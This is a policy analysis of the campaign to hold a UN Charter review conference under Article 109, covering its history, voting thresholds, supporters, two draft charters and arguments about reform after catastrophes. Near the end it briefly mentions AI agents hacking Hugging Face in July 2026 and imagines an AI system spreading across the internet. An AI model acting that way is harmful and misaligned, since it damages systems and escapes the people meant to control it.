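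The Paris Call is easy to join, yet it lacks the essential countries and most of the affected ones, which is a stronger criticism than its small size. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on 9 November, and by the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had also signed. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), the British government wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes China and the United States.

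Starting small and expanding later is probably the fastest way to get useful rules, but countries that join late usually have to accept terms that others wrote. They could reasonably ask to be consulted earlier on the parts that affect them most. The Paris Call says that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Small countries that buy AI from abroad have as much at stake in this as the countries that build it, but only a few of these small countries have signed the Call.

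## The campaign to review the Charter under Article 109

More than 140 of the UN's 193 members were not among the 51 founders that wrote its Charter. Article 109 allows all members to hold a general conference to review the whole text. They have never held one, but since 2024 a growing number of governments have suggested it.

### The promise made in San Francisco

The smaller states at the San Francisco conference disliked the veto, but the great powers would not join without it, and Article 109 was part of the compromise. *Reforming the UN Charter*, Fiker Institute's report on a 2025 symposium, cites the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros as saying that 17 states accepted the Charter only after the article promised a review within ten years, which they took as an implicit promise to abolish the veto. John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, acknowledged that the Charter would not have been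 accepted without an opportunity to review it "in the light of experience", as Haner (2026) recalls in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*.

Campaigners call this the "San Francisco promise", but Article 109 guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a review conference. If no conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's eleven members could then approve it, which made a conference easier to call. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any change to the Charter, so delegates who expected the review to end the veto were relying on those five to give it up.

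In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed in December, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. The Assembly also said the conference should take place under "auspicious international circumstances", and asked a committee of all the members to recommend a date and place. In *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Bellion-Jourdan (2026) reads this wording as a diplomatic way of recording that states had not agreed to go ahead.

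The committee never found the right moment for a review conference. In *Reviving Article 109*, Sharei counts six renewals of its mandate between 1957 and 1965. The committee last met in September 1967, and that December the Assembly kept it "in being" without setting another deadline. Sharei argues that the 1955 decision is still valid because no later vote withdrew it, and that only political effort has been missing since. He is right that the veto could not legally prevent a conference. But it may still have discouraged one, since many governments presumably saw little point in a review whose results the Soviet Union could refuse to ratify.

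### What the procedure requires today

| Step | Votes needed | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call the conference | 129 of 193 Assembly members, and any nine of the fifteen Council members | No |
| Recommend a change | Two thirds of the conference, with one vote per state | No |
| Bring the change into force | Ratification by 129 members, including all of the permanent five | Yes |

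The first step is difficult because the 129 votes required are two thirds of all members, not just of those voting. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 65 governments doing any of these can stop a conference. The 117 votes that approved the UN's AI panel in February 2026 would not have been enough. Nor would the 118 governments that, by Sharei's count, now support the French and Mexican proposal for voluntary restraint in using the veto, after eleven more African countries joined in May. The nine votes needed in the Council could be easier to get, because nine of its ten elected members would be enough.

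At the last step, each country ratifies a Charter change through its own constitutional process. The United States Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members could block a change that every other country had ratified.

The permanent members can also veto ordinary amendments under Article 108. Ryan argues in *Reviewing the UN Charter* (2026) that sceptics who prefer to amend the Charter gradually would therefore meet the veto "one proposal at a time". The veto also counts against a conference, which would have no more legal power to amend the Charter than the General Assembly has, and would need nine Security Council votes that an ordinary amendment does not. The practical advantage of a conference is that governments could bargain over the whole Charter at once. A permanent member might accept some limit on its veto in return for, say, more control over the budget,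 whereas an amendment that dealt only with the veto would offer it nothing in return.

### Who supports a review

The current campaign grew out of a meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi in 2024. The coalition, first called the UN Charter Reform Coalition, relaunched as Article 109 in New York on 22 September 2025. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, gave the main speech, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*. PeaceNexus, a foundation that supports the coalition, describes the aim in *Article 109* as making Charter renewal a normal idea. The coalition wants a conference but does not say what the conference should decide. Leaving this open helps it attract governments that want different things, but it also postpones the disagreements.

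The Club de Madrid, a coalition member and forum of more than 100 former heads of state and government, has been more specific about the changes it wants. It recommended a conference in June 2026. According to the coalition's own report from Madrid, the former leaders wanted to shift power from rich countries to the Global South and give international bodies more power to regulate and raise money.

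Serving governments have mostly been vaguer. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a review conference in November 2024. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed one at the General Assembly in September 2025, and Haner reports that Romania called for one in mid-2026. Germany said only that the initiative was "interesting". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter "should also be reviewed". Haner adds that 148 countries called for UN reform in the 2025 debate, but many may have meant a larger Security Council or a smaller budget.

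Kyrgyzstan, which won a seat on the Security Council in June 2026, seemed likely to go furthest. Its president, Sadyr Japarov, told his diplomats to prepare amendments and promised to submit them in September. When he spoke to the Assembly that month, he proposed reforming and enlarging the Council, according to the state news agency Kabar. This is a familiar request, not a motion to call a conference. No government is known to have submitted such a motion by early December 2026. In November, Ryan was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork.

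Several supporters also want incompatible things. Brazil, India and Japan hope for permanent seats on the Security Council, which some of their neighbours have opposed for decades. The supporters could all vote to hold a conference and then fail to reach a two-thirds majority for any particular change. Kofi Annan's attempt to enlarge the Council in 2005 failed in roughly this way.

### Two designs for a new Charter

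Some reformers have already written the text that a conference might discuss. Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published *World Peace Through World Law*, an article-by-article revision of the Charter, in 1958, while the Assembly's committee was still looking for a conference date. The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) does the same. Lopez-Claros, who has also argued for putting shared values first, directed the project, and former ministers and UN officials reviewed the draft.

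| | Clark and Sohn | Second Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | One Assembly, with between 1 and 30 representatives per country according to population | One vote per state in the General Assembly, plus a Parliamentary Assembly of 400 to 800 members |
| Main security body | An Executive Council of 17, answerable to the Assembly | A Security Council of 25, including the present permanent five |
| Veto | Abolished | Kept, but two thirds of both assemblies can override it |
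| Enforcement | A standing UN force, after all countries have disarmed | A standing peace force and a disarmament agreement, with details in separate protocols |
| Global risks | UN inspectors and a UN nuclear authority | Binding resolutions on threats to human survival |
| Money | Taxes that members collect for the UN | Members' dues, with borrowing and perhaps taxes later |

Clark and Sohn thought that the UN could enforce world law only if no country had an army capable of resisting it. Under their plan, all countries would disarm together over about ten years, supervised by UN inspectors, until they had only police forces. The UN would meanwhile build an army of several hundred thousand professional soldiers. A nuclear authority would take charge of dangerous material, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had proposed in 1946. The plan was consistent, because nobody could use a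 veto or an army to escape the rules, but it required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their weapons. Both governments publicly proposed general disarmament over the next few years, but they never agreed on how inspectors would check it.

The Second Charter proposes much smaller changes. The permanent five would keep their seats on the Security Council, and five new members, one from each region, would serve renewable six-year terms. Fifteen others would serve for three years. A substantive decision would need 17 of the 25 votes and no veto. If a veto stopped a resolution, a two-thirds vote in both the General Assembly and the Parliamentary Assembly could put it into effect. The introduction describes this as a power for exceptional situations, but the article contains no such limit.

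Past votes suggest that governments would sometimes use the override. The Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine with 141 votes and demanded a ceasefire in Gaza with 153, both above 129. The Parliamentary Assembly's vote is harder to predict. National parliaments or voters would choose its members, who could not take instructions from governments, though this rule would do little to protect delegates who must return to authoritarian states. Small countries would have far more seats than their populations justify. In the Forum's example of an 800-seat assembly, the 67 smallest countries have 134 seats for 1% of the world's people, while the two largest have 76 seats for 36%.

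Article 15 of the draft would let the two assemblies pass binding rules in an emergency that "threatens human species survival in whole or in part", if four fifths of each agreed. The rules would override conflicting treaties and could apply to companies as well as states. They could not single out a country or restrict states more than necessary, and the International Court of Justice could strike them down. The drafters mention environmental catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and pandemics, but the wording would also cover AI.

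Four fifths of the General Assembly is 155 states, so 39 could block a rule, and even the Gaza vote would have fallen two short if abstentions counted as votes against. The article also excludes action on threats to the peace, which remains with the Security Council. The Council has treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat, so an emergency rule on these weapons might be unlawful under the article that the drafters intended for them. A state that wanted to delay a rule on military AI could make the same argument in court.

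The Second Charter also lacks Clark and Sohn's answer to a powerful state that refuses to obey. Its planned peace force would be useless against a country with nuclear weapons, and the proposed disarmament agreement has no terms yet. The drafters kept the veto partly because they expected the permanent five to resist its abolition. But other states could override this veto, so it would protect the five much less, and they would have nearly as much reason to refuse ratification as if it were abolished.

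*Reinventing the United Nations* (Daley, 2026) suggests a way round them. The American constitution of 1787 took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the existing rules required all thirteen to agree to amendments. The founders of the UN likewise wrote a new charter instead of amending the League of Nations' Covenant. Willing states could in principle do this again. In both precedents, though, the most powerful states took part, and the 1945 Charter could not take effect until all five future permanent members had ratified it. A new organisation without China, Russia and the United States might work well for some purposes, but it would have no authority over most nuclear weapons or most frontier AI.

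### A conference that amends nothing

Ryan accepts that the prospects for amendment are bleak, but argues that a conference could be useful without amending the Charter. The permanent five would have to defend their privileges in front of every other member. Governments could also adopt declarations that need no ratification, such as a promise to revive the neglected rule that a party to a dispute abstains from votes on its peaceful settlement. He hopes public pressure could change minds, as it did when the permanent five ratified the enlargement of the Council, which most of them had not supported in 1963.

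Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, but this public pressure has not stopped the vetoes. A conference would attract more attention and might last for months, so its effect could be larger. But a government that will accept worldwide criticism to protect an ally in wartime will probably accept it to protect the veto itself. Pressure seems more likely to work on smaller requests. Britain and France, which no longer use their vetoes, might agree to formal limits if the alternative were to defend the veto alongside Russia.

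Opponents also worry that a conference could weaken the UN's commitments on human rights and equality for women. Some governments would like this, and a general review would let them raise it. The ratification rule that protects the veto would also protect these commitments, because removing them from the Charter would require the consent of all five permanent members. But a conference could still adopt a declaration that interprets them narrowly. Ryan suggests that the resolution calling the conference could limit its scope and begin by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles. A majority that wanted to weaken the commitments could also do so without a conference, since the Assembly can adopt declarations in any year.

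The more serious objection is probably that a review would take diplomats' attention away from other work. Ryan expects the preparation alone to take years. Diplomats from small missions, some with only a few staff, would have to follow it while also negotiating on pandemics and AI, and the UN80 cuts have left fewer officials to help them. Even the Global Governance Forum, which favours deep reform, has published an essay warning that reworking the existing system could bring only marginal progress or leave states more divided and mistrustful. At the Charter's anniversary in June 2026, the president of the General Assembly told members that their responsibility was "to defend the Charter", according to a United Nations transcript. A government that sees the ban on the use of force under attack may not want to reopen the treaty that contains it.

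Governments have held formal negotiations on Security Council reform since 2009 without agreeing on a package. If a Charter review conference replaced those talks, it would take less extra time than it first appears.

### Changing how states negotiate

Bellion-Jourdan, a former diplomat, takes no position on whether the Charter needs a review. He thinks UN negotiations often fail because nobody designs them properly. Governments pick a chair for regional balance rather than skill, circulate a draft and then argue over it from behind nameplates. He cites Russia's complaint that delegations never sat at one table to negotiate the Pact for the Future paragraph by paragraph.

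Under his alternative, organisers would ask every government, before any formal decision, what it wants from the process, leaving aside what it wants in the Charter. Diplomats would talk confidentially, without nameplates, about their fears and interests. Small groups, chosen at random to break up the usual blocs, would work through possible futures, and participants might rehearse the conference as a game. The next Secretary-General could then revive the 1955 committee, which a member state may still ask to convene, or the Assembly could set up something new. He advises against asking the International Court of Justice whether the old committee still has legal force, because a ruling could take a long time and might be unfavourable.

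These methods could help clear up misunderstandings. For example, a small state that opposes a review because it fears losing its equal vote might learn in a private conversation that hardly anyone is proposing this. The methods would help less with disagreements over the veto, because the permanent five already understand the other side and want to keep their veto. Bellion-Jourdan hopes for a "win-win" outcome but does not explain what could compensate Russia for losing the power to block sanctions against itself.

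He also suggests aiming for consensus in both the Assembly and the Council before calling a conference. This would give every government a veto over a decision that the Charter deliberately exempts from the veto. The suggestion still makes some sense, because a permanent member that had agreed to the conference would be more likely to ratify its results. Reformers have to choose between calling a conference soon, over the objections of great powers, and waiting for a consensus that may never come but would give the conference a better chance of changing the Charter.

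### Does major change require a catastrophe?

Many people doubt that any negotiating method will matter until something terrible happens. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that global institutions only change greatly in response to a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the UN, and he traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

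*The Ukraine War and UN Reform* (2022), a lecture from the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, divides crises into three levels. Major wars involving superpowers can change the international system fundamentally. Smaller crises can change how institutions work, as when the Suez crisis helped to establish UN peacekeeping. Others are wasted opportunities, such as the 2003 Iraq war, which led to much talk of Charter reform but no change to the Security Council, though the UN did gain a Human Rights Council and a commission on peacebuilding. The lecture judged that the war in Ukraine was not a "new San Francisco moment", and nothing in the four years since has contradicted that. Its reasons were that the Council still functioned on other subjects, many countries saw the war as a European problem, and China was cautious about change.

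A fairer test of the claim that big reforms follow disasters would include reforms without a disaster and disasters without reform, because anyone who starts from a reform and looks back will nearly always find a disaster. Chesterman himself gives the 1987 ozone agreement as a case of swift action. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without first suffering a biological war. In the 1990s they gave up their power to block trade rulings because they wanted better access to each other's markets. Hiroshima led to negotiations in 1946, but they failed, and the atomic agency opened only twelve years after the bombing. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the treaty that followed is still not in force.

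So governments can make new treaties and specialised agencies without a catastrophe. The claim that they need one is more plausible for changing who holds power in the world's main security body, but there it rests on just two cases, the League and the UN. The wars that preceded them not only frightened people but also defeated some great powers, which let the winners write the rules in their own favour. A pandemic or an AI disaster might kill as many people without giving any group of countries that power. Governments might then blame each other and close their borders, as many did in 2020.

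### Risks that may allow no second attempt

Learning from catastrophe works only if enough people and institutions survive to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each disaster of a certain kind has a 20% chance of being too large to recover from. Even if governments always reform after the first, there is a 20% chance that they never get the opportunity. If it takes two disasters to persuade them, the chance of ruin rises to 36% (1 − 0.8²), and if it takes three, to 49%. The Global Governance Forum makes the same argument without numbers in its essay, writing that the world cannot risk waiting for another San Francisco.

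The risks differ in how much warning we are likely to get. Natural pandemics vary widely in size, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 prompted new health rules after fewer than 1,000 deaths. For nuclear war, the warnings have been near misses. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, and within a year the American and Soviet governments had set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. With advanced AI, nobody knows whether small accidents will come before a large one. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage. Governments and companies have since made only voluntary agreements, so the warning has not had much effect so far.

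Reformers can also prepare before a crisis. Allied governments began planning the UN long before the Second World War ended, and had drafted most of the Charter by the autumn of 1944. A draft like the Second Charter could be useful in the same way, even if no government supports it now, because leaders in an emergency tend to use plans that already exist. States could also agree in advance on what would trigger action, although they refused to do this even for Guterres's modest emergency platform. Article 15 of the Second Charter would be too slow for some dangers, because two assemblies with up to 993 votes between them would first have to agree that human survival was at stake. An AI system spreading across the internet might do its damage before they met.

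A Charter review would be slower still. It would take years of preparation and a conference, and then countries would have to ratify the result. Ratification took 20 months for the enlargement of the Security Council, which was popular and fairly harmless. If governments began in 2027, a new Charter could hardly take effect before the early 2030s, so any rules for AI systems built before then would have to come from somewhere else.
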